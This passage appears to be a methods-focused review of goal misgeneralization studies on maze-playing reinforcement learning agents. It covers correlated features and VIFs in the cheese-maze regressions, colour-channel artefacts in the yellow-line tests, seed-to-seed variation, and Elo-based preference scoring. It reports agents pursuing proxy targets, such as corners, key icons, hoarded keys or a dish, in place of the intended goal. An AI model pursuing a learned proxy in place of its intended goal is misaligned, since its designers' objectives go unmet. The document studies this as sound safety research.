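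Six features beat the baseline on their own, all with negative coefficients. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region, at 77.5% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision point reached 76.1%, and the number of steps between them reached 75.4%. The four distances from the decision point to the corner or the 5×5 region scored between 70.8% and 71.2%, and the cheese's position in the grid scored 71.3%.

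A feature can affect the agent's choice even if predictions that use it score no better than the baseline, because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%. Suppose the agent gets the cheese in 88% of mazes with a nearby fork and 55% of mazes with a distant one, and the two kinds are equally common. The best prediction is "cheese" for both, so knowing where the fork is does not improve accuracy, even though the capture rates differ by 33 percentage points. Scoring the predicted probabilities would avoid this problem.

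The team also drew heatmaps of the capture rate by cheese position, using 10,000 mazes with a decision point. The agent got the cheese essentially every time when it was within the 5×5 region, and less often as the cheese moved away from the corner. The decline was not linear, so a single coefficient describes it only roughly. Some areas of the map had little data. The sparsest 5×5 patch contained 35 mazes, which gives a rate near 50% a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so the mix of maze sizes also changes with distance.

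### Why correlated features mislead

The team's first analysis had kept four features. One of them, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the 5×5 region, had a coefficient of +1.326, which suggested that the agent was more likely to get the cheese when the fork was farther from the corner. The researchers had expected the opposite. Dan Braun, a reader, objected that the coefficients of correlated features are unreliable and even their signs may be misleading. He suggested plotting the correlations and checking how much the coefficients changed on a different dataset.

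His objection applies to the two measures of distance between the decision point and the cheese, the number of steps and the straight-line distance. Their correlation across the sample is 0.886, so straight-line distance would predict the policy's behaviour well even if the policy responded only to steps. Only mazes where one distance is short and the other is long can show which one matters, for example where the cheese is just behind a wall but many steps away.

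The variance inflation factor, or VIF, measures how much this lack of independent variation hurts. To find it for a feature x, the analyst predicts x from all the other features and calculates R², the share of x's variance that the prediction explains. Only the remaining share, 1 − R², varies independently of the other features. In an ordinary linear regression with n levels and error variance σ², the variance of x's coefficient is

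σ² / [n × Var(x) × (1 − R²)]

If x were unrelated to the other features, R² would be 0 and the last factor would disappear. Correlation therefore multiplies the variance by

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

With only two features, R² is the square of their correlation. For the two distances to the cheese, it is 0.886² ≈ 0.785, so

VIF = 1 / (1 − 0.785) ≈ 4.65

Peli Grietzer reports variance inflation factors (VIFs) of 4.64 for steps and 4.66 for straight-line distance, in a model that also includes the distance from the cheese to the corner. That third feature has a VIF of 1.05, so it is almost independent of the other two. A VIF of 4.65 slightly more than doubles the standard error, because the standard error is the square root of the variance. The formula is an approximation for logistic regression.

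The team treats a VIF above 4 as a warning. *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions* notes that other researchers use cut-offs of 3, 5 and 10, and recommends checking whether the coefficients stay stable when a feature is removed. This check is better than any fixed threshold, since the two distances would trigger a warning with a cut-off of 4 but not with a cut-off of 5.

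Correlation also links the errors in the two estimates. As *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains, positively correlated features can get negatively correlated coefficients. If chance makes the coefficient for steps too negative, the one for straight-line distance tends to be too positive, and the predictions hardly change. With a correlation of 0.886 and both features on the same scale, the difference between the two coefficients is about four times as uncertain as their sum. It can therefore take much less data to show that distance to the cheese matters than to show which kind of distance matters.

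A study of 20 clay pigeon shooters provides an extreme example. Age and years of training had a correlation of 0.928. Years of training had a correlation of +0.650 with the outcome, but its coefficient was −2.12 in a regression that also included age. *When suppressor effects may reflect multicollinearity artifacts* treats this reversal as a sign of collinearity.

### The six-feature regression

The team next put the six features that had beaten the baseline into one model, and averaged the coefficients over 2,000 random splits.

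| Feature | Accuracy alone | VIF | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to 5×5 region | 77.5% | 107.52 | 0.282 |
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | 107.96 | −2.522 |
| Straight line, cheese to decision point | 76.1% | 5.16 | −0.523 |
| Steps, cheese to decision point | 75.4% | 5.43 | −1.200 |
| Steps, cheese to 5×5 region | 73.5% | 8.01 | −0.003 |
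| Steps, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% | 7.88 | 1.142 |

The two VIFs above 100 belong to features that measure nearly the same thing, because the 5×5 region surrounds the corner. A VIF of 107.96 means the other features explain 99.1% of the variance in the distance to the top-right square. This makes the standard error of that feature's coefficient about ten times as large as it would be if the feature were uncorrelated with the others. The coefficients of 0.282 and −2.522 therefore do not show that the agent is drawn to cheese far from the region and close to the corner.

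The model was still right 84.1% of the time. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* also distinguishes between models for prediction, which can tolerate correlated features, and models for explanation, which correlated features can distort.

Mini and colleagues kept the three features whose coefficients never changed sign over the 2,000 splits. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square and the two distances from the cheese to the decision point. A model with only these three features had an accuracy of 82.4%.

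| Feature | Coefficient in the three-feature model |
|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 |
| Steps, cheese to decision point | −0.577 |
| Straight line, cheese to decision point | −0.516 |
| Intercept | 1.355 |

These coefficients are too large to be effects per square. At −0.577 per step, a 20-step walk would lower the log-odds by more than 11 and make a capture almost impossible. The features were therefore probably standardized, with one unit equal to one standard deviation. If so, the agent gets the cheese about 79% of the time when all three distances are average, and about 49% of the time when the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner and the other two distances stay average. The team warns against relying on the exact sizes of the coefficients and treats their signs and stability as the evidence.

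### How well the three features hold up

To test whether each feature was needed, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without straight line, cheese to top-right square | 75.9% |
| Without steps, cheese to decision point | 81.9% |
| Without straight line, cheese to decision point | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner clearly carries information that the others lack. It scores 77.3% alone, and adding the two distances to the decision point raises the score by about 5 percentage points. Removing either of those two lowers the score by less than one point, because the other provides most of the same information.

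The weakest result concerns straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese. Peli Grietzer reports that in a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping this feature did not reduce accuracy, although the other main patterns reappeared. He calls this the team's biggest source of doubt about the feature. Mini and colleagues report in their appendix only that the conclusions held on a second dataset, and in their main text they make a stronger claim than the regression supports, that the network's pursuit of cheese is "perceptually activated" by visual closeness.

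The two batches may not conflict. An accuracy loss of 0.7 points is about 37 of the 5,239 levels. Suppose the models with and without the feature make different predictions on 5% of levels, or 262. Chance would often produce a gap of up to 32 levels between them even if they were equally accurate. The first batch would then be weak evidence for the feature, and the second would be compatible with a small effect or none.

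The post and the paper also differ in two places. One is the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision point in the six-feature model, which is −0.523 in the post and +0.523 in the paper. The paper's plus sign is probably a misprint, because the coefficient is negative in the three-feature model and the paper says that it never changed sign.

The paper and the post also disagree about a test on 200 random subsets of the features. The paper reports that none of the three chosen features changed sign, while the post reports "a few sign flips" in the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner. The post's version is plausible because some subsets would have included the distance to the 5×5 region, which is nearly identical. Flips in those subsets would be weak evidence about the policy, but flips in subsets without that feature would be more worrying.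 Neither account specifies where the flips occurred.

### A sign flip can also be a correction

The team's rule for choosing features assumes that a feature's sign is correct when the feature is considered alone. But that sign can be misleading if the feature varies with another one, and adding the other feature can correct it.

The number of steps from the cheese to the corner may be such a case. In a maze without loops, the only route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision point, so

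steps(cheese, corner) = steps(cheese, fork) + steps(fork, corner)

When the team added a fourth feature, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner, its coefficient was +1.099 and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. If the regression holds the steps from the cheese to the fork constant, this distance can grow only when the corner is further from the fork. The positive coefficient could therefore simply mean that a longer walk from the fork to the corner makes the agent more likely to choose the cheese.

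The result of adding a fifth feature, the straight-line distance from the fork to the 5×5 region, fits this reading. Its coefficient was +1.239, and the coefficient for steps from the cheese to the corner fell to +0.038. Both features measure how far the fork is from the corner, so one can replace the other. On its own, the fork's distance from the corner has a negative coefficient, perhaps because mazes with distant forks also tend to have distant cheese.

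Peli Grietzer prefers not to interpret these extra features, because their contributions do not add up and don't match any intuitive mechanism. The identity above suggests a mechanism, but the regression cannot confirm it. Lengthening the walk from the fork to the corner without changing the cheese branch would test it directly.

### The other twelve networks

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression for the networks trained with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each.

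| Region in training | Steps, fork to cheese | Straight line, fork to cheese | Straight line, cheese to corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
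| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
| 14×14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

The coefficients for steps and for the distance from the cheese to the corner are negative in every network. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is negative in eight of the other 12 networks, zero in three and positive in one. The zeros do not prove that straight-line distance has no effect on those networks' choices, because an L1 penalty often keeps one of two correlated features and removes the other.

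The relative sizes of the two fork-distance coefficients are unreliable, as the 5×5 row shows. In the full sample, the network had coefficients of −0.577 for steps and −0.516 for straight-line distance. With about 550 mazes, the same network had coefficients of −0.348 and −0.745, so straight-line distance went from the weaker feature to the stronger one. Both pairs add up to −1.093. The exact match is luck, but the correlation between the features would produce a stable sum with an unstable split.

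Without the penalty, each of these two coefficients would have a standard error of at least 0.2, given 550 mazes, a capture rate of 71% and a VIF of 4.65. The coefficient of +0.150 for the 14×14 network is therefore compatible with a small negative effect, and most of the differences between neighbouring networks are too small to interpret.

### How choosing levels changes the correlations

The correlations in a sample depend on which levels the experimenter keeps. Suppose the cheese can be anywhere in a 9×9 maze, ignoring walls. Its horizontal and vertical distances from the top-right corner are then uncorrelated. If the experimenter discards the levels with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, the two distances have a correlation of about −0.42, because any remaining cheese that is close to the corner horizontally must be at least five squares away vertically, and vice versa. In a 25×25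 maze, the same filter removes a much smaller share of the squares and creates a correlation of only −0.09.

Filtering can also hide a relationship. The heatmaps show near-perfect capture when the cheese is inside the 5×5 region, so removing those levels removes much of the contrast between near and distant cheese. The filter is still right for a study of new situations, because the discarded levels resemble the training levels, but the coefficient then describes only how behaviour varies outside the region. For a network trained with a 10×10 region, the same filter leaves many levels with the cheese where it could appear in training.

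Readers therefore need to know exactly which levels a study removed. Mini and colleagues describe two filters, but Peli Grietzer mentions only the one for decision points and reports the same 5,239 levels. Anyone repeating the analysis should check the code, because including the easy levels would probably make the distance from the cheese to the corner look more important.

Mixing mazes of different sizes also creates correlations between features. Suppose half the mazes are small and half are large, and two distances each average 5 squares in the small mazes and 15 in the large ones. Within each size, the distances are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 3. In the combined sample, their correlation is about 0.74, only because both are longer in large mazes. Maze size is not among the 11 features, so if it affects the choice in some other way, that effect could be mistaken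 for an effect of distance. Analysing each size separately would show whether this happens.

Neither of the team's filters depends on what the agent did. Discarding levels based on their outcome, such as those where the agent ran out of time, is riskier because the layout may have caused that outcome.

### Changing one distance at a time

More data would narrow the uncertainty, but a regression on randomly generated levels cannot rule out the influence of a feature that nobody measured. An experimenter who controls the maze can change one distance and observe the effect.

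*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In training, the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which end held the pill. The trained agent went to the correct end about 99% of the time when the floor and pill still matched, but only about half the time when the researchers moved the pill at random without changing the floor. A second agent, trained on all combinations of floor and pill position, still found the pill in 99.6% of runs. A regression on the matched mazes could not have separated the effects of floor and pill position, because the two were perfectly correlated, which makes the variance inflation factor (VIF) infinite.

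Among the hand edits to the cheese maze, those that changed the number of steps to the cheese give the best evidence. The policy was less likely to turn towards the cheese when the walk was longer. Peli Grietzer says that edits to the distance from the cheese to the corner also changed how often the agent got the cheese. He calls the team's experience with editing the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese "mixed and limited", because such edits are harder to make.

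Changing the walls can change the number of steps without moving any landmark, but changing a straight-line distance requires moving the cheese or the fork. Moving the cheese usually also changes its distance from the corner, which is the strongest predictor in the regression, so the new cheese position must be as far from the corner as the old one.

In a maze without loops, removing a wall between two passages creates a loop and blocking a passage cuts off part of the maze, so the experimenter has to do both in a way that leaves every square reachable by exactly one route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate training levels with random edits that don't have this restriction, which can add or remove a wall or move the mouse's start square and may leave the cheese unreachable. For a controlled comparison, a program should recalculate all the distances after each edit and reject the maze if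 any distance other than the intended one has changed. It should also check that the decision point and the first move towards each target have not changed.

### A balanced design for straight-line distance

A set of four mazes can vary the number of steps from the fork to the cheese independently of the straight-line distance between them. In a 25×25 maze, for example, the fork can be 16 squares left of the top-right corner and 4 below it. The cheese is either 16 left and 12 below, or 12 left and 16 below. Both cheese positions are exactly 20 squares from the corner in a straight line, but the first is closer to the fork. The experimenter can rearrange the walls in the cheese branch to make the walk from the fork to either position 16 or 24 steps.

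| Cheese position | Straight line, fork to cheese | Straight line, cheese to corner | Short walk | Long walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 left, 12 down | 8.0 | 20 | 16 steps | 24 steps |
| 12 left, 16 down | 12.6 | 20 | 16 steps | 24 steps |

All four mazes have the same route from the start to the fork, the same route from the fork to the corner, and the same first move towards each target. Steps and straight-line distance are now uncorrelated, so their VIFs are 1. The experimenter reads the log-odds of moving towards the cheese at the fork in each maze. Comparing the two columns gives the effect of steps, and comparing the two rows gives the effect of straight-line distance.

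The closer cheese is always in the same part of the picture, so the network might be responding to that position. Reflecting each maze across the diagonal from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner solves this problem. The reflection preserves every distance but swaps the two cheese positions, so each position is the closer one in half the mazes. It also changes the move toward the cheese from down to left, and the move toward the corner from right to up. This balances any bias toward a particular direction and the unequal number of network outputs for each move.

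The experimenter should repeat this set of eight mazes with many different arrangements of the remaining walls. If the effect of straight-line distance varied between sets with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, 100 sets would give its average a 95% margin of error of about 0.2. An average clearly below zero would show that the policy responds to straight-line distance when the number of steps is equal. If the whole 95% interval lay close to zero, straight-line distance could have at most a small effect on the choice in mazes like these, and its coefficient in the original regression would probably reflect its correlation with the number of steps.

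## Checking appearance and position cues

Like distances, a target's colour, shape and usual position can vary together in a maze, and a policy can rely on any of them. To test colour against shape, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and trained an agent to reach it. They placed the line randomly on each level so that position gave no clue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it pursued the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The team took this to mean that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape.

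The 95% interval for this figure is about 82% to 94%. Like the margins for other capture rates, it accounts for chance variation in the levels but not for variation from retraining the agent. It also does not show that colour was what attracted the agent.

### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined the experiment, starting with the network's input images. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels, and a program shrinks the drawing to 64×64. On a 25×25 grid, each square ends up two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. Where they remained, each was one to four coloured pixels. So in many test levels, the red line that the agent seemed to be rejecting was missing from its input.

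A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an indifferent agent goes to whichever one it can see, with even odds if it sees both or neither. It sees both objects in 40% of levels, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. Its share of gems is

0.40 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.65

The difference in visibility could therefore make an indifferent agent look as if it preferred the gem, but it would not produce 89%. The difference probably also affected training. On about half the training levels, the agent had to find a line it could not see, so besides learning to approach the line, it may have learned a search routine, such as following the left wall.

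The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours for their 5×5 maze, where neither disappears. The first agent they trained there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the faulty pictures alone don't explain the original result.

### Colour channels

They then trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the random seed, and varied the colour of the line in the test. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem, although several navigated well and had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer navigate competently.

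Changing the line from red to green made more difference than expected if the agents were pursuing yellow. The likely explanation is how computers store colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, called channels, which hold the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward in training whichever it uses.

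On a black background, the possibilities lead to different choices:

| What the agent relies on | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Gem | Gem | No definite prediction |
| Line shape | Line | Line | No definite prediction |
| Green channel only | Gem, because the red line is invisible | Sees both, but only the line has the trained shape | Green line |
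| Red channel only | Sees both, but only the line has the trained shape | Gem, because the green line is invisible | Red line |

An agent that uses only the green channel would seem to seek colour in the first test and shape in the second, so "prefers colour to shape" would be a poor description of what it learned. Shape may still matter to it, since the gem and the green line are equally bright in that channel and something else must decide between them.

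This account alone doesn't explain why the red line and the green line gave such different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, which contain more of some colours than others, making objects stand out better in some channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. On grey backgrounds, the difference disappeared, but many more agents navigated badly in the tests.

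The choice between a red and a green line is the most direct test of the channel explanation, because the two objects have the same shape and neither is yellow. The 100 agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly between the two. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Agents that preferred the red line lost some of their navigation skill, while those that preferred the green line did not. The researchers suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse might explain this difference.

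If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a regression across the 100 agents, the two preferences were positively correlated (R² = 0.56), so a little over half of the variation in the original test is associated with the choice of channel. Sampling error probably explains little of the rest, because each agent was tested on 1,000 levels, which keeps the standard error of each preference below 2 percentage points. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned the line's shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

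Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across training seeds, and most agents in the larger study also chose the gem over the red line. Retraining alone would therefore not have shown that this preference depended on an arbitrary detail of what each agent had learned. Showing that required changing the colour of the rival object and testing many agents.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their small maze may be too uniform for agents to learn anything general about shape. They expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape.

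### A result the channels do not explain

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears in only the red channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. They then tested these agents with a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the training target in the red channel, yet about half the agents pursued the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

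In another of their tests, the same group of agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, and some picked the red line more than 80% of the time. An agent that pursued only the red line would pick it less often, because it would sometimes touch the other line by accident. These agents may therefore have been avoiding the green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. A yellow line contains green, so an agent that avoids green might avoid it too and go for the red gem. An experimenter could check this by gradually adding green to a pure red line until it is yellow, and recording when each agent switches to the gem.

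### How many agents to train

An agent's preference can differ from the average for its training method, and more test levels cannot reveal by how much. Suppose an experimenter trains k agents and tests each on n levels. If the agents' true preferences have a standard deviation of τ and the average preference is p, the standard error of the measured average is approximately

√[τ² / k + p(1 − p) / (kn)]

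If p = 0.89 and τ = 0.10, the standard error with one agent is about 0.10 whether the agent runs on 102 levels or 10,000. With ten agents and 102 levels each, it falls to about 0.03.

Differences between seeds can easily be this large. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), 20 agents learned to reach assigned squares on an 8×8 grid. They had the same environment, network design and learning rule, but their success rates in evaluation ranged from 26% to 67%, with a mean of 44% and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. With that much variation, the average of three agents has a 95% margin of error of about 33 points, compared with about 6 for the average of 20. Success in training did not reliably predict these differences. Two agents that both succeeded 41% of the time in training scored 47% and 26% in evaluation.

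The direction of an effect can also change between training seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether policies act on their own reasoning, repeated each of its two training methods with three seeds. Under the method that rewarded accuracy, the measured dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against controls from the same run, so a researcher with only one of these agents could have confidently reported a positive or a negative effect, depending on the seed. Results also varied more between seeds than between the two training methods.

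### Rare agents

Some behaviours appear in so few agents that even 100 training runs would probably miss them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White has full red, green and blue values, so an agent had more ways to detect the target. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, on 1,000 levels per pair.

Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well. Two others did not prefer the white line they had trained on over a yellow line, as if they ignored the blue channel. One navigated very well in every test and had no colour preference. Another lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, each identical to its training target, so the presence of a second object was enough to disrupt it.

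With only one case among 512, the true frequency could plausibly be anything from 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. If it is 1 in 512, a study of 100 agents has an 82% chance of finding no such agent, and a study would need about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Searching for outliers also produces false alarms. One agent seemed to have circular preferences, favouring cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, and purple over cyan. But the figures were all between 45% and 50%, and the researchers considered the pattern almost certainly a statistical artefact. Testing 512 agents in 11 ways gives 5,632 results, and about 280 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if no agent had any preference. An agent that seems unusual therefore needs a second test on new levels.

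### Icons on the screen

In Keys and Chests, another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

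The top right corner of the screen shows icons of the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these icons instead of opening the remaining chests. It seems to have responded to anything that looked like a key, even outside the maze. An experimenter who recorded only the agent's final position could have mistaken this for a preference for the top right corner. Moving the icons to another corner, or hiding them, would distinguish between the two explanations.

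Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their version by giving the network one channel for uncollected keys and another for the keys it carries. They measured hoarding by the average number of keys carried. Their test levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys had more than it could use. Collecting a few keys early is weaker evidence of hoarding, because the best route to the chests can include a short detour for several keys at once.

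### Encoding one target more strongly

In the same team's dish game, the cheese and the dish share a square in most training levels, so an agent can learn to pursue either. The team made the dish more prominent by giving the network six identical input channels for it and only one for the cheese. With one channel each, the two goals would have been symmetrical. The researchers added the extra channels to encourage agents to pursue the dish and produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization.

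A simplified network shows why copies could have this effect. Suppose it has one weight per channel and adds up the weighted inputs. While the cheese and the dish are on the same square, all seven channels carry the same signal, so a training update changes each weight by the same amount, δ. The total weight changes by 6δ for the dish and δ for the cheese. If all the weights start near zero, the network ends up responding six times as strongly to the dish as to the cheese. A real network has many layers, so the ratio will differ, but the copied signal still has an advantage. The same reasoning may apply to the yellow gem, which appears in two colour channels, while the red line appears in only one.

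The team tested different numbers of dish channels. With one channel, all the training methods were fairly robust to misgeneralization, even when levels that separated the cheese from the dish were rare. Adding channels made agents trained on a fixed random mix of levels much more likely to pursue the dish, but had little effect on agents trained with methods that sought out high-regret levels. The 1% threshold reported earlier for the dish game therefore applies to the six-channel encoding, and it would probably be lower with a single channel. Making the proxy more prominent is reasonable when comparing training methods, but the results are then weak evidence of how often agents would choose the wrong target if both were equally easy to detect.

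### Start squares and padding

*Understanding and controlling a maze solving policy*, a forum post about the work by Mini and colleagues, points out that the mouse always starts at the bottom left of the cheese maze. The top right corner is therefore up and to the right of the start. A policy could favour up and right whenever a junction offered a choice, and at many forks this habit would be indistinguishable from seeking the corner. A policy could not solve these mazes by moving only up or right, because many routes include moves down or left.

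Forks where the route to the corner begins with a move down or left can distinguish a policy that seeks the corner from one with a directional habit. The first should take that route, while the second should tend to take the other branch. Moving the start square is less informative for a network without memory, because it has no record of where the mouse began. With a fixed start in training, though, the mouse seldom visited some parts of the maze, such as the bottom right, so poor navigation from there could be a capability failure. The start matters more for an agent with memory, because "go to the corner opposite the start" is another possible goal.

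Padding creates a similar link between size and position. The game centres small mazes in the 25×25 grid and fills the space around them with walls. The top right square of a 5×5 maze is therefore ten squares from the top and right edges of the picture, while the same square of a 25×25 maze touches both edges. An agent trained on every size cannot succeed by always heading for the same point in the picture, but it could learn a separate point for each size. Putting a small maze off-centre in the padding would test this, because the corner would then be somewhere the agent has never seen it in a maze of that size.

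Small mazes also need separate treatment when the training cheese could be anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. In a maze of 5×5 or smaller, that region is the whole maze. The agent has already met cheese in every part of such mazes, so they do not test how it behaves when the cheese is somewhere new.

### Place and turn learning in rats

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats in the 1940s. If a rat always starts from the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm, it could be learning to go to a place or to turn left. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish separated the two in 1946. They started rats from opposite arms. In one task the food stayed in the same place, and in the other it moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the place task much faster. Two years later, Blodgett and McCutchan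 got the opposite result with a different test. They trained rats with one start and one food location, in plain surroundings with a single reflective disc as a landmark. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room, most rats still made their usual turn.

Restle (1957) argued in *Discrimination of cues in mazes* that rats use whatever relevant cues are available, rather than being place learners or response learners by nature. He argued that the importance of each cue depends on how much information it provides and on what the animal can sense. Later experiments support this. Goodman reports that rats tend to learn places in rooms with many visible landmarks and turns in bare rooms, and that long training often shifts them from places to turns. In *Place versus response learning revisited*, well-trained rats showed both strong place learning and strong response learning when experimenters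 tested each separately. A single conflict test therefore shows which cue controls the choice under those conditions, but the animal may have learned the other cue too. The same caution applies to maze agents, whose apparent preference for colour changed with the background and the rival object.

### A checklist for appearance and position

1. Inspect what the agent sees. Save the pictures at the resolution the network receives and view each channel separately. Count how often each target disappears, and look for icons or borders that could act as cues. Then run the agent with every target invisible. Some of the agents in the 5×5 maze still ended these episodes in an average of 38 steps, compared with 96 for random movement, so they must have had some way of searching without seeing a target.

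2. Swap one feature at a time. For an agent trained on a yellow line, compare a yellow line with a yellow gem to test shape, and a yellow line with lines of several other colours to test colour. Only then set the two features against each other, using more than one rival colour. Include a maze with two copies of the training target, to check that a second object does not itself disrupt navigation.

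3. Counterbalance positions. Run every maze twice, exchanging the two objects between runs. An agent that goes to the same object both times is following its appearance, and one that goes to the same square both times is following position or the layout of the maze. Across the whole set, vary the direction of the first move towards each target and the place of small mazes within the padding.

4. Retrain with new seeds. Count each agent as one observation and plot its preference separately, next to a measure of its competence. Ten agents are enough to show whether a strong preference is common, but they would miss a behaviour that occurs in one training run out of ten about 35% of the time. If the agents disagree, report how many favour each target, because an average near 50% could come from indifferent agents or from two groups with opposite preferences.

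## Comparing many targets and training histories

A conflict test with two objects reveals only one preference of one agent. Brown and Young (2026) ran hundreds of these tests on each agent and placed the results on a single scale. They also varied which objects the agents learned to reach and in what order, so they could link preferences to training history.

### Objects, mazes and training stages

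Brown and Young generate 8×8 mazes in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall, and discard any maze with an open square the agent cannot reach. The 12 training objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). In one-stage training, an agent learns to reach one of these objects, such as a red cross. In two-stage training, the same network then trains on a second goal object. Some stages also include a distractor, an object that is not the goal.

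The tests add a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each of the 298 agents ran 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of more than 8 million episodes. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or "neither" if it reached no object.

### From pairs to scores

To summarize an agent's 276 results, Brown and Young use Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. Each object has a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

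P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. "Neither" counts as a competitor with a score of 0, so the agent usually fails to reach an object with a negative score, even when nothing else attracts it. To fit the scores, Brown and Young split each three-way result into three two-way comparisons, each leaving out one outcome.

Suppose an agent produces the first two rows of this table:

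| Objects in the maze | First object | Second object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross and blue ring | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Blue ring and black diamond | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Red cross and black diamond (predicted) | 67% | 11% | 22% |

The odds against "neither" are 3 for the red cross, 1 for the blue ring and 0.5 for the black diamond, which gives scores of 191, 0 and −120. The last row follows from these scores. If the agent actually reached the black diamond more often than the red cross, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of scores could fit all three pairs.

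An agent that chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. It picks each option with probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the option's value. The likelihood methods use the same rule for single moves, while here it applies to a choice between objects. Elo scores are the same values in different units, with about 174 points to one unit of v.

### What accuracy on unseen pairs shows

Brown and Young tested the scores by fitting them to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicting the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the unseen pairs, excluding near-ties in which the two objects' shares were less than 10 percentage points apart. The predicted probabilities were off by 9.2 points on average. Some of this error is sampling noise, because even a perfect prediction of an even split would differ from the share observed over 100 episodes by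 about 4 points on average.

A single scale therefore describes most of each agent's choices, which would be impossible if the preferences were random or mostly circular. But Elo scores also assume that the log-odds add up across pairs, and high accuracy does not show that they do. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes cycle-free preferences that Elo ranks wrongly. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time, it prefers A to both B and C. Yet B gets the highest Elo score, because B's average share is 70% and A's is 55%.

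A false model can also predict well. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the assumption behind Elo on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis and comparisons of language models. They rejected it for all eight, but Elo and similar systems still predicted results better than more flexible systems in six. They attribute this mainly to sparse data, since a flexible system needs many games per player. Brown and Young's data are not sparse, with 2,300 episodes per object for each agent. They are closer to the Hearthstone data, where 27 players had about 4,600 games each and the flexible systems did better. A more flexible model might therefore capture structure in the maze results that Elo misses.

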